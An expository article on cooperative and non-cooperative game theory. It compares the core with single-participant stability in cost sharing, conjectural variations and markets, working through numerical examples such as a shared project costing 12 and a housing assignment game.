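# Single-agent stability of payments and allocations, compared with the core

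## Payments, allocations and the two tests of stability

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, an arrangement is stable if nobody taking part can gain by upsetting it. This condition can be applied to single participants or to groups. An arrangement has unilateral stability if no single participant can gain by acting alone while the others react in some stated way. The core is the set of divisions of a gain or a cost that no group of participants, of any size, can gain by upsetting together.

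Both tests apply to arrangements such as prices in a market, the bill for a shared road, contributions to a public good, or a treaty that its members can leave. An arrangement can pass either test and fail the other. Economists traditionally studied cost sharing through cooperative game theory, which includes the core. As Gopalakrishnan (2013) notes in a thesis, computer scientists have more recently taken up the one-person version, in which each participant chooses which resources to use.

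### Terms, and a project that costs 12

An allocation specifies who receives which goods or services, or which shared resources a group buys. Payments are the money that participants hand over for it. A participant's payoff is what the allocation is worth to her in money, minus what she pays. If a road is worth 10 to her and she pays 6, her payoff is 4. Because payoffs are measured in money, participants can transfer them one for one by paying each other. This assumption is called transferable utility.

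Payments satisfy budget balance if they add up exactly to the cost. An arrangement satisfies individual rationality if every participant gets at least the payoff she could secure alone.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are considering a project that costs 12. It is worth 10 to Ada, 6 to Ben and 4 to Cleo, and half a project is worth nothing to anyone. Together they value it at 20, so building it produces a gain of 8. None of them would build it alone, since even Ada would spend 12 to get 10. Payments of 6, 4 and 2 balance the budget and leave payoffs of 4, 2 and 2. These payments are also individually rational, because everyone gets at least the payoff of zero they would have alone.

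### The core

A coalition is any group of participants, from one person to everyone. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the largest total payoff its members can obtain without help from outsiders. For a market, *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition* (Shapley and Shubik, 1963) describes this as what the members achieve if they trade strictly among themselves. In the example, a coalition builds the project only if its members' combined value for it exceeds 12, so v(S) is the larger of zero and that combined value minus 12.

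| Coalition | Combined value | Combined value minus 12 | v(S) | What the core requires of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | −2 | 0 | Ada pays at most 10 |
| Ben | 6 | −6 | 0 | Ben pays at most 6 |
| Cleo | 4 | −8 | 0 | Cleo pays at most 4 |
| Ada and Ben | 16 | 4 | 4 | Together they pay at most 12 |
| Ada and Cleo | 14 | 2 | 2 | Together they pay at most 12 |
| Ben and Cleo | 10 | −2 | 0 | Together they pay at most 10 |
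| All three | 20 | 8 | 8 | Together they pay exactly 12 |

A blocking coalition is one that can do better for each of its members alone than the proposed arrangement does. With transferable utility, a coalition can block exactly when v(S) is larger than the sum of the payoffs its members would get under the proposal, because the members can then split the difference. The core is the set of payoffs that no coalition can block. Writing u for a participant's payoff and N for the coalition of everyone, the conditions are:

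- the payoffs of all participants sum to v(N);
- for every coalition S, the sum of u over the members of S is at least v(S).

In the example, the one-person conditions limit each payment to the payer's own value, and the conditions for pairs set a minimum payment for the person left out. The three payoffs sum to 8 and Ada and Ben must together get at least 4, so Cleo's payoff is at most 4. That is her whole value for the project, so her payment cannot be negative. Similarly, Ada and Cleo must together get at least 2, so Ben's payoff is at most 6 and his payment is at least zero. The condition for Ben and Cleo adds no further restriction. Ada pays at least 2, because Ben and Cleo together pay at most 10 of the 12. The core therefore consists of all non-negative payments that sum to 12 and charge nobody more than their own value.

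This is a large set, in which Ada may pay anything from 2 to 10. She gets the entire gain if the payments are 2, 6 and 4, and none of it if they are 10, 2 and 0. Both are in the core, as is the equal split of 4 each. Core payoffs need not be fair in any ordinary sense. The lecture notes *The Core* give the example of two people who can each get 5 alone and 20 together. Any split of the 20 that leaves each of them at least 5 is in the core, including 5 and 15, even though their positions are identical.

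Suppose that Ada pays 8, Ben pays 6, and Cleo receives 2 for agreeing to take part. The budget balances and nobody has a negative payoff, but the proposal is outside the core because Ada and Ben are a blocking coalition. They get 2 and 0, a total of 2, when they could have 4 by building without Cleo. If they built without her and paid 7 and 5, each would be better off by 1.

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, traces the idea of the core to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 described agreements that no group could upset and called them "final settlements". He meant them as an alternative to competitive equilibrium, the market outcome in which everyone takes prices as given. Serrano credits Donald Gillies with bringing the core into game theory in 1959, but Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley defined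 it first, in 1955.

### The same conditions for costs

Many applications start from a cost to be divided and assume that everyone will get the service. The natural quantity is then c(S), the cost at which the members of S could serve themselves, and the core inequality is reversed. Payments are in the core if they sum to c(N) and the members of each coalition S together pay at most c(S).

Kesselheim (2021) illustrates the core with train tickets in *Cost Sharing*. Five friends can buy single tickets at 2 euros each or one group ticket at 5 euros, so a coalition's cost is 2 euros per head up to a maximum of 5. If each friend pays 1 euro, the payments are in the core because no coalition could travel more cheaply on its own. Payments of 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 are also in the core, even though two friends travel free. Payments of 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0 are outside the core because the friend who pays 3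 could buy a single ticket for 2, and she and the friend who pays 2 could travel together for 4 instead of 5.

The cost form and the gain form coincide when every coalition does best by serving all its members. Then v(S) is the members' combined value minus c(S), so their payoffs sum to at least v(S) exactly when their payments sum to at most c(S). The two forms differ in the project example. Any coalition that builds the project must spend 12, so c(S) is 12 for every coalition, and the cost conditions allow any non-negative payments that sum to 12. Ada could then pay the whole 12, at a loss of 2. The gain form excludes this because Ada can go without the project, an option that v(S) includes and c(S) does not.

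### Why a core can be empty

Some games have no core payoffs. Strass (2026), in *Cooperative Games*, describes three hospitals that each need access to an X-ray machine. A machine that serves one or two hospitals costs $5 million, and one that serves all three costs $9 million. Three separate machines would cost $15 million, so the three hospitals save $6 million by sharing the large machine, while any two save $5 million by sharing a small one. If the three split their saving equally, each gets $2 million, but any two could leave and get $2.5 million each. An unequal split does not help, because every pair would still need at least $5 million to stay. Each hospital belongs to two of the three pairs, so the total saving would have to be at least half of $15 million, or $7.5 million, which is more than the $6 million available.

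Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 found the general condition of which this is a case. It can be stated in terms of timetables in which each player divides one unit of time among the coalitions she belongs to, including the coalition of herself alone. All members of a coalition must give it the same fraction of their time, and the coalition earns that fraction of its value. A game is balanced if no timetable earns more in total than v(N), what everyone earns by working together full time. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, a game with transferable utility has a non-empty core if and only if it is balanced. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, use a slightly different picture, in which each player distributes fractions of "himself" among various activities.

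One half of the theorem says that if the core is nonempty, no timetable can earn more than v(N). Payoffs in the core give the members of each coalition S a total of at least v(S). Multiplying each of these inequalities by the fraction of time for which S is active, then adding them up, gives the timetable's earnings on the smaller side. On the larger side, each participant's payoff appears exactly once, because their fractions sum to one, so the total is v(N). The converse follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, by which the smallest total payoff that would satisfy every coalition equals the most that any timetable can earn. If that amount is no more than v(N), there is enough to satisfy every coalition.

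The timetable that shows the hospitals' core is empty has each hospital spend half its time with each of the other two. The three pairs, each working half time, earn 7.5 in total, more than the 6 that all three hospitals earn together. In the project that costs 12, the same timetable earns half of 4 + 2 + 0, which is 3, far below the 8 that all three people earn together. The other timetables have either one pair working full time and the third person alone, or all three alone, and none earns more than 4. The project's game is therefore balanced, as it must be, because we already know of payments in its core.

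A core is empty when small coalitions are too productive relative to the whole. Shapley and Shubik's paper of 1963 shows the effect in steps, with three players who get 3 in total and nothing individually. If a pair gets 0, every division that gives nobody a negative payoff is in the core. If a pair gets 1, the core shrinks to a hexagon around the equal split. If a pair gets 2, only the equal split remains, and if a pair gets 3, the core is empty. The core becomes empty as soon as a pair can get more than 2, because the players would then earn more than 3 under the half-time timetable, which yields one and a half times the value of a pair.

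### One person at a time

The best-known test of unilateral stability comes from the mathematician John Nash. It uses a different description of the situation, in which each player chooses from a set of strategies and everyone's choices together determine everyone's payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only her own. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that at least one equilibrium exists if there are finitely many players and strategies and players may choose at random among their strategies, so the set of equilibria, unlike the core, cannot be empty under these conditions.

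A year later, Nash (1951) distinguished non-cooperative from cooperative game theory in *Non-Cooperative Games*. The non-cooperative theory is based on "the absence of coalitions", meaning that each participant acts independently, without communicating with the others. In a cooperative game, the players can communicate and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces their agreements.

The two concepts differ both in who may deviate and in what a deviation is. A player who tests a Nash equilibrium changes her own choice and takes the others' choices as fixed, whereas a coalition that tests a core payoff leaves the whole arrangement and gets only what its members can produce. This difference matters even when the coalition has only one member, so a payoff in the core need not be unilaterally stable, even though the core conditions cover coalitions of every size. If Cleo pays 2 towards the project,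 the core condition for her compares her payoff of 2 with the zero she would get on her own. It does not cover whether she would rather stay in the project and pay 1, which depends on what Ada and Ben would do about the missing money.

Unilateral stability does not imply membership of the core either. Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo each pledge an amount, that they build if the pledges reach 12, and that otherwise nobody pays. If all three pledge nothing, that is a Nash equilibrium. Ada could bring the project about by herself only by pledging 12, for something worth 10 to her, and the others are worse placed still. Yet all three together are forgoing a gain of 8, and Ada and Ben could have 4 without Cleo. Nash's 1951 paper contains a bare version of the same thing, a two-player game in which both get 1 if they both choose their first option and zero in every other case. Both choosing the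 second option is an equilibrium, and Nash himself labelled it an example of instability. (A test that lies between the two, strong equilibrium, lets groups change their choices together while outsiders keep theirs.)

### What the core conditions leave open

The core conditions involve only each participant's total payment, not who pays for which item. Suppose that the 12 consists of 7 for a well and 5 for a pipe, and that Ada, Ben and Cleo pay 6, 4 and 2. Ada might put all her money into the well and Ben all his into the pipe, with Cleo adding 1 to each. Or Ada might put 5 into the pipe and 1 into the well, with Ben and Cleo putting all their money into the well. The totals are the same, so either both versions are in the core or neither is. But a participant considering withdrawing her money from an item will care who else is paying for it, so one version can be unilaterally stable when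 the other is not.

The other omission concerns people outside the deviating coalition. Serrano points out that the standard model defines what a coalition can achieve by assuming that outsiders cannot prevent it. More general models drop this assumption and let a coalition's prospects depend on what other people do. The project shows why such models might be useful. Cleo's value on her own is zero because she cannot afford to build alone, but Ada and Ben value the project at 16 and would gain by building it without her. If it is something like a street lamp, whose light they cannot keep from her, leaving could be worth 4 to Cleo rather than zero if they build it, but the list of coalition values does not determine whether they would.

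## What the others do when one participant pays less

Suppose Cleo pays 1 instead of 2 towards the project, which costs 12. She gains 1 if Ada or Ben makes up the difference, but loses her whole payoff of 2 if neither does and the project fails. The claim that nobody can gain by a deviation (a change in their own payment or behaviour) therefore has no definite meaning without a reaction assumption, which specifies what the deviator expects the others to do next.

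The core payments of 6 for Ada, 4 for Ben and 2 for Cleo are unilaterally stable under some assumptions about how the others react when one participant pays less, but not under all of them.

### Five reactions to the same cut

Suppose the project is all-or-nothing and each person expects the others to keep their payments fixed, as in a Nash equilibrium. If Ada pays 5 instead of 6, the total is only 11, the project fails, and her payoff falls from 4 to zero. Ben or Cleo would also end up with a payoff of zero by paying less, so the payments are stable. The same is true of all the other core payments, since nobody pays more than her value in any of them. But it is also stable for nobody to pay.

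Suppose that each person expects the others to make up any shortfall, as long as they do not have to pay more than the project is worth to them. Ben and Cleo together value the project at 10, so Ada expects to pay only 2 of the 12 it costs. Ben expects to pay nothing because Ada and Cleo value it at 14, and Cleo expects to pay nothing because Ada and Ben value it at 16. In general, each person can cut her payment to 12 minus the others' combined value, or to zero if that number is negative. Payments are stable only if nobody pays more than this limit. Here the limits add up to only 2, so no payments that cover the cost are stable.

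These limits are also called Clarke pivot payments, after the economist Edward Clarke. They come from a method for finding out what a project is worth to people who might lie about it. An organiser asks all three for their values, builds the project if the answers sum to at least 12, and charges each person only the part of the cost that the others' stated values do not cover. Ada pays 2 whether she says 10 or 5, so she has no reason to understate her value. But the organiser collects only 2 towards the cost of 12, leaving a deficit of 10.

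The deficit arises because the three expectations are incompatible. Each pivot payment is the lowest payment that the person makes anywhere in the core, and no two people can make their lowest payments at once. If Ada pays 2, Ben and Cleo must pay their full values of 6 and 4. If Ben and Cleo both pay nothing, Ada must pay 12 for something worth 10 to her. The same conflict occurs in any such project that produces a gain and that at least two people value. A pivot payment leaves each person with the whole gain or her whole value, whichever is smaller, and these payoffs always sum to more than the gain.

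Some projects can be built in part. Suppose the 12 would pay for a road whose length and value to each person are proportional to the money spent on it. Half a road then costs 6 and is worth 5 to Ada. The core is the same as before, because a coalition that values the full road at more than 12 does best to build all of it, and any other coalition does best to build none. But a cut in one person's payment has a different effect. If the others' payments stay fixed, each unit that Ada withdraws saves her 1 and shortens the road by a twelfth, which reduces its value to her by only 10/12. She would therefore withdraw all 6 and still get half a road, raising her payoff from 4 to 5. Ben could similarly raise his payoff from 2 to 4, and Cleo could raise hers from 2 to about 3.3, but if all three withdraw their payments, no road is built.

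People might instead respond to a cut by making cuts of their own in the same proportion. If Ada halves her payment to 3, Ben and Cleo halve theirs to 2 and 1, and the three get half a road. Everyone's payoff is halved too, and Ada's falls from 4 to 2. Nobody wants to start such a round of cuts unless her payoff is negative, so payments are stable whenever nobody pays more than her value. (Kantian equilibrium involves a similar calculation, but as *Peer-to-Peer Network* (2023) explains, a Kantian follows a moral norm and does not speculate about how others will react.)

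Finally, the others might exclude anyone who pays less than her agreed amount, or withdraw their own money. If paying less would leave her with nothing, she will pay any amount up to her value. This is the same condition as for proportional cuts, although the reaction is much harsher.

The table shows what happens if Ada, whose payoff is 4 when she pays 6, considers paying 5.

| What Ada expects | Her payoff if she pays 5 | Stable payments that cover the cost |
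|---|---|---|
| The others' payments stay fixed, and the project is all-or-nothing | 0 | All core payments |
| The others make up the shortfall | 5 | None |
| The others' payments stay fixed, and the road gets shorter | 4.17 | None |
| The others cut in proportion, and the road gets shorter | 3.33 | All that charge nobody more than her value |
| The others exclude her or withdraw their money | 0 | All that charge nobody more than her value |

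### How far this agrees with the core

In this example, the last two conditions in the table also describe the core if payments cannot be negative. They do not if payments can be negative. When Ada pays 8, Ben pays 6 and Cleo receives 2, nobody would risk exclusion, but Ada and Ben are a blocking coalition. The conditions also fail to describe the core when smaller groups have lower costs. Suppose three hospitals share a $9 million X-ray machine and each pays $3 million. An expelled hospital would have to spend $5 million on its own machine, so none would provoke expulsion, but the core of that game is empty.

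If outsiders can affect what a coalition gets, the core needs its own assumption about how they react. Suppose the project is a street lamp, and any two people who would gain by building it do so when the third leaves. Cleo could then leave and get 4, and Ben could leave and get 6. The whole gain is only 8, so no division can satisfy both, and the core is empty. If a departure stops the project instead, the core is as large as before.

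Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, list several versions of the core that differ in how a deviating coalition expects outsiders to respond. In the α-core, it expects them to do whatever hurts it most. In the δ-core, it expects them to stay together and maximise their joint payoff, and in the γ-core, it expects them to act separately. A coalition that expects the worst has less reason to deviate, and in a class of games in which outsiders always have exactly one equilibrium response, the γ-core is contained in the α-core.

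Even without such external effects, people may look further ahead than the core conditions require. *Stability and Allocation in a Three-player Game* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which each player can get 1 alone, players 1 and 2 can get 5 together, either of them can get 3 with player 3, and all three can get 7. Payoffs of 1.2, 3.9 and 1.9 are in the core. (The paper prints 4.9 for player 2, apparently a misprint, since the payoffs must sum to 7.) But if player 1 leaves, player 2 will want her as a partner and must offer her at least 2 to keep player 3 from making a better offer. Player 1 therefore gains by leaving, even though she would get only 1 alone.

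Their second example has the opposite result. Each player can again get 1 alone, but players 1 and 2 can get 6 together, player 3 can get 5 with either of them, and all three can get 8. Payoffs of 3, 3.5 and 1.5 are outside the core because players 1 and 3 could get 5 together instead of 4.5. But Wu and his co-authors argue that once the three have split up, players 1 and 2 would pair up and leave player 3 with 1. Player 3 is better off with 1.5, so she has no reason to leave the group.

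### One rule for a project of variable size

For the road, a single number r can describe three of the reactions in the table. Let v_i be the value of the whole road to participant i, and suppose she expects the others to change their total payment by r for each unit change in hers. If r is positive, she expects them to change their payment in the same direction as she does, and if it is negative, she expects them to offset her change.

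When she pays 1 less, total funding falls by 1 + r and the road loses (1 + r)/12 of its length. She saves 1 and loses v_i(1 + r)/12 in value. She will therefore not cut her payment when

v_i(1 + r) ≥ 12.

In other words, she behaves as if the whole road would cost her 12/(1 + r), and she keeps paying if it is worth that much to her. The earlier results are special cases:

- If the others' payments stay fixed, r = 0 and the condition is v_i ≥ 12. None of the three values the road that highly, so they all cut to zero.
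- If the others replace every unit she withdraws, r = −1 and the left side is zero. She always wants to cut, until the others are no longer willing to fill the gap. For Ada, that happens when her payment reaches 2.
- If the others cut in proportion and she pays p_i, a cut of 1 by her leads to cuts of (12 − p_i)/p_i by them. Then 1 + r = 12/p_i, and the condition becomes v_i ≥ p_i.

With payments of 6, 4 and 2, the proportional reaction makes r equal to 1 for Ada, 2 for Ben and 5 for Cleo. Much weaker reactions would be enough to deter each of them from cutting. The minimum r is 0.2 for Ada, 1 for Ben and 2 for Cleo. In Ada's case, Ben and Cleo need only withdraw 0.1 each for every unit she withdraws. Cleo needs the strongest deterrent because she values the road least, so she loses least if it is shorter.

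If value is not proportional to length, the same comparison applies to the next unit of money. A participant stops cutting her payment when the value she would lose by cutting another unit, including the effect of the others' reaction, equals what she would save.

### Conjectural variations

Economists call r a conjectural variation because it is how much a participant conjectures that other people's behaviour will vary when she changes her own. The term comes from the study of oligopolies, which are markets with few sellers. Some papers define a separate number for each rival. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) uses a matrix that lists how much each seller expects every other seller's price to change when she changes her own. If all the entries are zero, the outcome is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

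In a market with two firms, a theorist can get any result between monopoly and perfect competition by choosing what each firm believes about its rival's response. Suppose that production is free and the price is 12 minus total output. If each firm expects its rival to change output by r units for each unit it changes its own, each produces 12/(3 + r). With r = 0, each produces 4 and the price is 4. This is the solution of Antoine Augustin Cournot, who assumed in the nineteenth century that each firm takes its rival's output as given. With r = 1, each produces 3 and the price is 6, as under monopoly. With r = −1, each produces 6 and the price falls to zero, as under perfect competition.

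Arthur Bowley introduced the idea in 1924. He observed that solving the two-firm problem requires knowing one firm's output as a function of the other's, and that this depends on "what each producer thinks the other is likely to do" (quoted in Holloway 1995, *Conjectural Variations with Fewer Apologies*). In 1933 Ragnar Frisch distinguished conjectural coefficients from those that describe what actually happens.

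A year later, Heinrich von Stackelberg objected that the two firms' beliefs could not both be true. Each of Bowley's firms acts as a leader and expects its rival to follow, so neither has a follower. Holloway calls this a logical flaw. A firm that replaces its rival's output with a fixed prediction no longer responds to what the rival actually does, so neither firm reacts, even though the theory assumes that firms do. In Cournot's theory, by contrast, firms expect no reaction but do react to each other.

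Wassily Leontief noticed an exception in 1936. Two firms might both act as leaders and find that their expectations were correct, which he called "not very probable, but nevertheless theoretically significant". The requirement that firms' expectations be correct is now called the consistency condition. According to *The escape from conjectural variations* (Giocoli, 2005), most economists in the debate up to 1949 refused to impose it, because it required too much foresight from firms and did not explain how they would reach equilibrium. Interest revived around 1980, especially after Timothy Bresnahan gave the condition a precise form in 1981.

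### Where the belief might come from

The main objection to conjectural variations is that in a game played once, with everyone choosing at the same time, nobody can react. If Ada pays less, Ben and Cleo have already decided what to pay. *Conjectural Variations and Evolutionary Stability* (Müller and Normann, 2005) quotes Andrew Daughety's complaint that the notion is "ad hoc", because models that use it do not explain how the belief arises. *Are 'Rational Conjectures' Rational?* (Makowski, 1987) argues that the supposedly rational versions depend on an invisible "deus ex machina" that does not itself optimise anything. The objection also affects empirical work, since economists have often estimated r from market data and treated it as a measure of how firms behave. *Competition in supply functions and conjectural variations* (Menezes and Quiggin, 2023) cites Peter Reiss and Frank Wolak,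 who see "little or no value" in this because, outside a few special cases, the number has no satisfactory economic interpretation.

One reply is to make the reaction part of the rules. An organiser could announce that anyone who pays less than her share may not use the road, or that everyone's payment will fall in the same proportion as the largest cut. Ben and Cleo then need not change their pledges in response to Ada, because the rule changes their payments for them. A refund rule does less, because it returns everyone's money if pledges fall short of 12, but Ada still has to guess what the others will pledge.

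Sugden (1984), in *Reciprocity*, discusses a more elaborate scheme by Joel Guttman, in which people first declare the rates at which they will match each other's contributions and then choose their basic contributions. Sugden's reservation is that real charities do not work this way. Britain's lifeboat service, for example, could perhaps ask donors to do this, but it does not.

Menezes and Quiggin take a similar approach to markets. In their model, a firm commits to a schedule of how much it will sell at each price, rather than a single output. Suppose that when the price rises by 1, total demand falls by 1 and a firm's rival sells 1 unit more. If the firm sells one more unit, the price and the rival's sales each fall by 1/2, so r = −1/2. The reaction now follows from the rival's strategy, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium in which firms choose the level of their schedules. But the model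 takes the slope of the schedules as given, so explaining r now requires explaining the slope.

People can also react to a cut in payment if the project is repeated. Suppose the three build a road like this every year, and if anyone cuts her payment, all of them stop paying from the next year on. This threat is credible because paying nothing is the stable outcome of a single year with fixed payments. Ada would gain 1 in the year she stopped paying and lose 4 in every later year. Ben would gain 2 and then lose 2 a year, and Cleo would gain about 1.3 and then lose 2 a year. If they value money a year from now at a fraction d of money today, Ada keeps paying when d is at least 0.2, Cleo when it is at least 0.4, and Ben when it is at least 0.5. The payments of 6, 4 and 2 are therefore stable if d is at least 0.5.

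Some economists treat conjectural variations as a shortcut for analysing repeated games. Müller and Normann cite a result by Luís Cabral, who showed that for a certain kind of repeated game with linear demand, some value of r always produces the same output in a single round as in the repeated game. They point out that this justifies the output but not the belief, since firms in the repeated game do not hold it. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* instead offers an explanation based on learning. Sellers who experiment with prices independently can reach the same outcomes, depending on how they design their experiments, without any explicit belief about their rivals.

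People can also react during negotiations, before anyone has paid. In *Stable Sets of a Strategic Public Good Provision Game*, Hirai (2014) studies a game in which each person divides her money between herself and a public good, and her satisfaction is the amount she keeps multiplied by everyone's total contribution. With three people who have 12 each, each contributes 3 in the Nash equilibrium, for a total of 9, while the efficient total is 18. Hirai then lets any person or group openly declare a change of contribution, and others can respond with their own changes. A total is stable if no group can gain by rearranging contributions within that total, and if some group gains by restoring the total whenever contributions add up to something else. The stable totals are those from 12 to 18, all higher than the Nash equilibrium total.

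### Beliefs that have to be correct

The remaining reply is the consistency condition, which requires r to match what the others would do if they responded optimally. This makes matters worse in Hirai's game. If everyone starts by contributing 3 and one person then contributes 1 less, the other two find it worthwhile to add 2/3 between them, so the correct r is −2/3 rather than zero. With 100 people, the other 99 would replace 99% of the cut. Sugden's 1984 paper contains a general version of this result, and he concludes that the assumption of fixed contributions "seems arbitrary" when so many people would adjust.

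But if all three people learn that r is −2/3, each has less reason to contribute, and the total falls from 9 to 3.6. With this new belief, the others would make up 6/7 of one person's cut, so the belief is wrong again. Correcting it reduces the total to about 1.6, and further corrections bring the total closer and closer to zero. In *Consistent conjectures and voluntary contributions to public goods*, Sugden (1985) argues more generally that people with correct beliefs expect others to contribute less when they themselves contribute more, which makes it even harder to explain why anyone gives at all.

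The decline is smaller if people benefit more from their own contributions than from other people's. Possajennikov (2016), in *Evolution of Consistent Conjectures in Semi-Aggregative Representation of Games*, calculates an example with three people who have 1 each and get half as much from another person's contribution as from their own. With the consistent belief, r is about −0.44 and each person contributes 0.28. If each person instead expects the others' contributions to stay fixed, the same equations give 0.33.

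Müller and Normann propose an evolutionary explanation for why people would come to hold consistent beliefs, in which firms with different beliefs compete and the more profitable beliefs spread. Suppose two firms face the earlier demand, with a price of 12 minus total output, but producing q units now costs q²/4. The consistent belief is r = −1/2. If both firms believe r = 0, each earns about 14.7. A firm that switches to −1/2 produces more, its rival cuts back, and it earns about 15.2 while the rival earns 11.3. If the rival also switches, both earn 12. A firm therefore earns more by believing −1/2 than zero, whichever of the two beliefs its rival holds, but both firms earn more if neither believes −1/2. McGinty (2021), in *Rational conjectures and evolutionary beliefs in public goods games*, finds the same pattern for public goods and calls it a prisoner's dilemma in conjectures, after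 the game in which each player does what is individually best and both end up worse off.

The explanation has two weaknesses. Müller and Normann assume that each firm knows the other's belief. Without that knowledge, the rival would have no reason to cut back when a firm switched to −1/2, so switching would lose its advantage. The model also restricts each belief to a single number. If beliefs can take more general forms, consistency may rule out nothing. *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) proves that every outcome satisfies a broader definition that Bresnahan proposed in 1983.

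Holloway (1995), in *Conjectural Variations and Public Economics*, argues that consistent beliefs lead to cooperation. In this argument, identical people act alike, so each can expect the others to match any change in her contribution, and everyone then contributes the efficient amount. Identical people do respond alike to changes that affect them all, such as a rise in everyone's income. But a deviation is a change by one person, and after she has made it, the others are no longer in the same position as she is. If Ada alone withdraws her money from the road, Ben and Cleo have no reason to withdraw theirs just because they used to be like her.

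## Markets: choosing at fixed prices, and the core

A shopper who buys one loaf fewer does not usually expect the baker to change the price. Economists build this expectation into the idea of competitive equilibrium, which consists of an allocation and a list of prices that satisfy two conditions:

- at those prices, nobody would rather have a different bundle (combination of goods);
- the market clears, meaning that people want to buy exactly as much as others want to sell.

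The first condition is a form of unilateral stability, since each participant considers only changes to her own purchases and sales. Under its reaction assumption, she expects the price to stay the same whatever she does, and to find a seller for anything she wants to buy and a buyer for anything she wants to sell. In the earlier market with two firms, this is the belief r = −1, where a firm that sells one more unit expects its rival to sell one less, leaving total output and the price unchanged.

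Either expectation may be wrong. If only one house is for sale, two people cannot both buy it at the posted price. But when the market clears, nobody wants more than she is getting, so nobody discovers that her expectation was wrong.

### One house and two buyers

Suppose a house is worth 4 to its owner, 10 to buyer A and 7 to buyer B. If A buys it at price p, the owner's payoff is p − 4, A's is 10 − p, and B's is zero.

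The weakest test is whether anyone would rather quit. The seller would quit at a price below 4 and A at a price above 10, so every price from 4 to 10 passes. But at a price of 6, B also wants to buy the house, so the market does not clear. B stops wanting it only when the price reaches 7, so the competitive equilibrium prices are those from 7 to 10.

The core gives the same range. The seller and A can gain 6 by trading, which is also the most that all three can gain, so the seller and A must get all of it and B must get nothing. Because B gets nothing and the seller and B could gain 3 by trading, the seller must get at least 3, which means a price of at least 7.

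| Price A pays | Who would rather quit? | Who wants a different bundle at this price? | Who could block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The seller | The seller and B | The seller alone |
| 6 | Nobody | B | The seller and B |
| 8 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| 11 | A | A | A alone |

The price of 6 fails both tests, but for different reasons. It fails the fixed-price test because B wants the house at 6 and assumes that she can have it. In the core test, B also needs the seller to agree, and both would gain by trading at 6.5, which would raise the seller's payoff from 2 to 2.5 and B's from zero to 0.5.

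This pair prevents A from cutting her payment from 8 to 6. Without B, the seller would do better to accept 6 than to keep a house worth 4 to her. The pair does not prevent a cut from 8 to 7.5, because B would not pay that much. The fixed-price test does not consider that cut, since A may not propose a new price. The core allows both 8 and 7.5, and it does not determine how the seller and A divide the 3 between the highest and lowest stable prices.

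### Why no group can do better than a competitive equilibrium

Every competitive equilibrium is in the core, whatever the number of goods and traders. To see why, let e_i be the goods participant i starts with and x_i those she ends up with, and let g_i(x) be how much more she values a bundle x than e_i. If p lists the price of each good, moving from e_i to x costs her p · (x − e_i), which is negative if she sells more than she buys. Her equilibrium payoff is g_i(x_i) − p · (x_i − e_i).

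1. Take any coalition S and suppose its members trade only with each other, in the way that gives them the largest total gain. Call the resulting bundles y_i. Then v(S) is the sum of g_i(y_i), and the bundles y_i contain the same goods in total as the members started with.
2. Each member could have chosen y_i at the posted prices. Since she preferred x_i, her equilibrium payoff is at least g_i(y_i) − p · (y_i − e_i).
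3. Add these inequalities for all the members. The payments cancel, because the members would be buying only from each other. Their equilibrium payoffs therefore sum to at least v(S), and S cannot block.
4. The same is true of everyone together, so all payoffs sum to at least v(N). They cannot sum to more, because the market clears, all payments cancel, and what remains is the gain from an allocation that the whole group could arrange. The sum is therefore exactly v(N).

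The last step also shows that a competitive equilibrium produces the largest possible total gain.

The members of a group could have done separately, at the fixed prices, anything the group could do in private. But someone who faces fixed prices can also consider buying things that nobody would sell her, so the fixed-price test may reject arrangements that no coalition could improve on.

### The assignment game

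Shapley and Shubik's *The Assignment Game I* (1971) describes a market in which this difference disappears. Each seller owns one house, each buyer wants one house, and buyers may value the same house differently. In this assignment game, the core payoffs are exactly the competitive equilibrium payoffs.

Let a_ij be the gain if the owner of house i sells to buyer j, which is the buyer's value minus the owner's, or zero if that is negative. A larger coalition can do no better than split into trading pairs, so an outcome is in the core exactly when the total gain is as large as possible, nobody has a negative payoff, and no pair can block. Seller i and buyer j, with payoffs s_i and b_j, cannot block when s_i + b_j ≥ a_ij.

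The table below uses the gains from one of Shapley and Shubik's examples and assumes that each house is worth 10 to its owner. The last column gives one set of competitive prices.

| | Value to buyer 1 | Value to buyer 2 | Value to buyer 3 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | 15 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| House 2 | 17 | 19 | 16 | 15.75 |
| House 3 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 10.50 |

At these prices, buyer 1 gains most from house 3 (1.50), buyer 2 from house 1 (4), and buyer 3 from house 2 (0.25). They all choose different houses, and the total gain to buyers and sellers is 2 + 8 + 6 = 16. Buyer 2 and the owner of house 2 would gain 9 by trading, more than any other pair, but the other four people could then gain at most 5 in total.

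Linear programming, the study of maximising or minimising a sum subject to linear constraints, explains why such prices always exist. Suppose buyers could buy fractions of houses, and let x_ij be the fraction of house i that buyer j gets. The problem is to maximise the sum of a_ij x_ij without selling more than the whole of any house or giving any buyer more than one house in total. Allowing fractions does not raise the maximum, because there is always a best solution that uses only whole houses.

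Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual. Here the dual is to find the smallest total payoff, with no negative payoffs, for which s_i + b_j ≥ a_ij for every pair. By the duality theorem, this smallest total equals the largest possible gain. The solutions of the dual therefore give every pair enough to prevent blocking while using only the gain that is available, which is exactly what the core requires. (The same theorem underlies the Bondareva–Shapley theorem and reappears in cost sharing.)

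Core payoffs become prices if the price of each house is set to its owner's value plus s_i. Buyer j can then gain at most a_ij − s_i from house i, which is no more than b_j. She gains exactly b_j from the house assigned to her, so she has no reason to choose another. Several houses may be equally good for her, but Shapley and Shubik show that such ties can always be broken without giving two buyers the same house.

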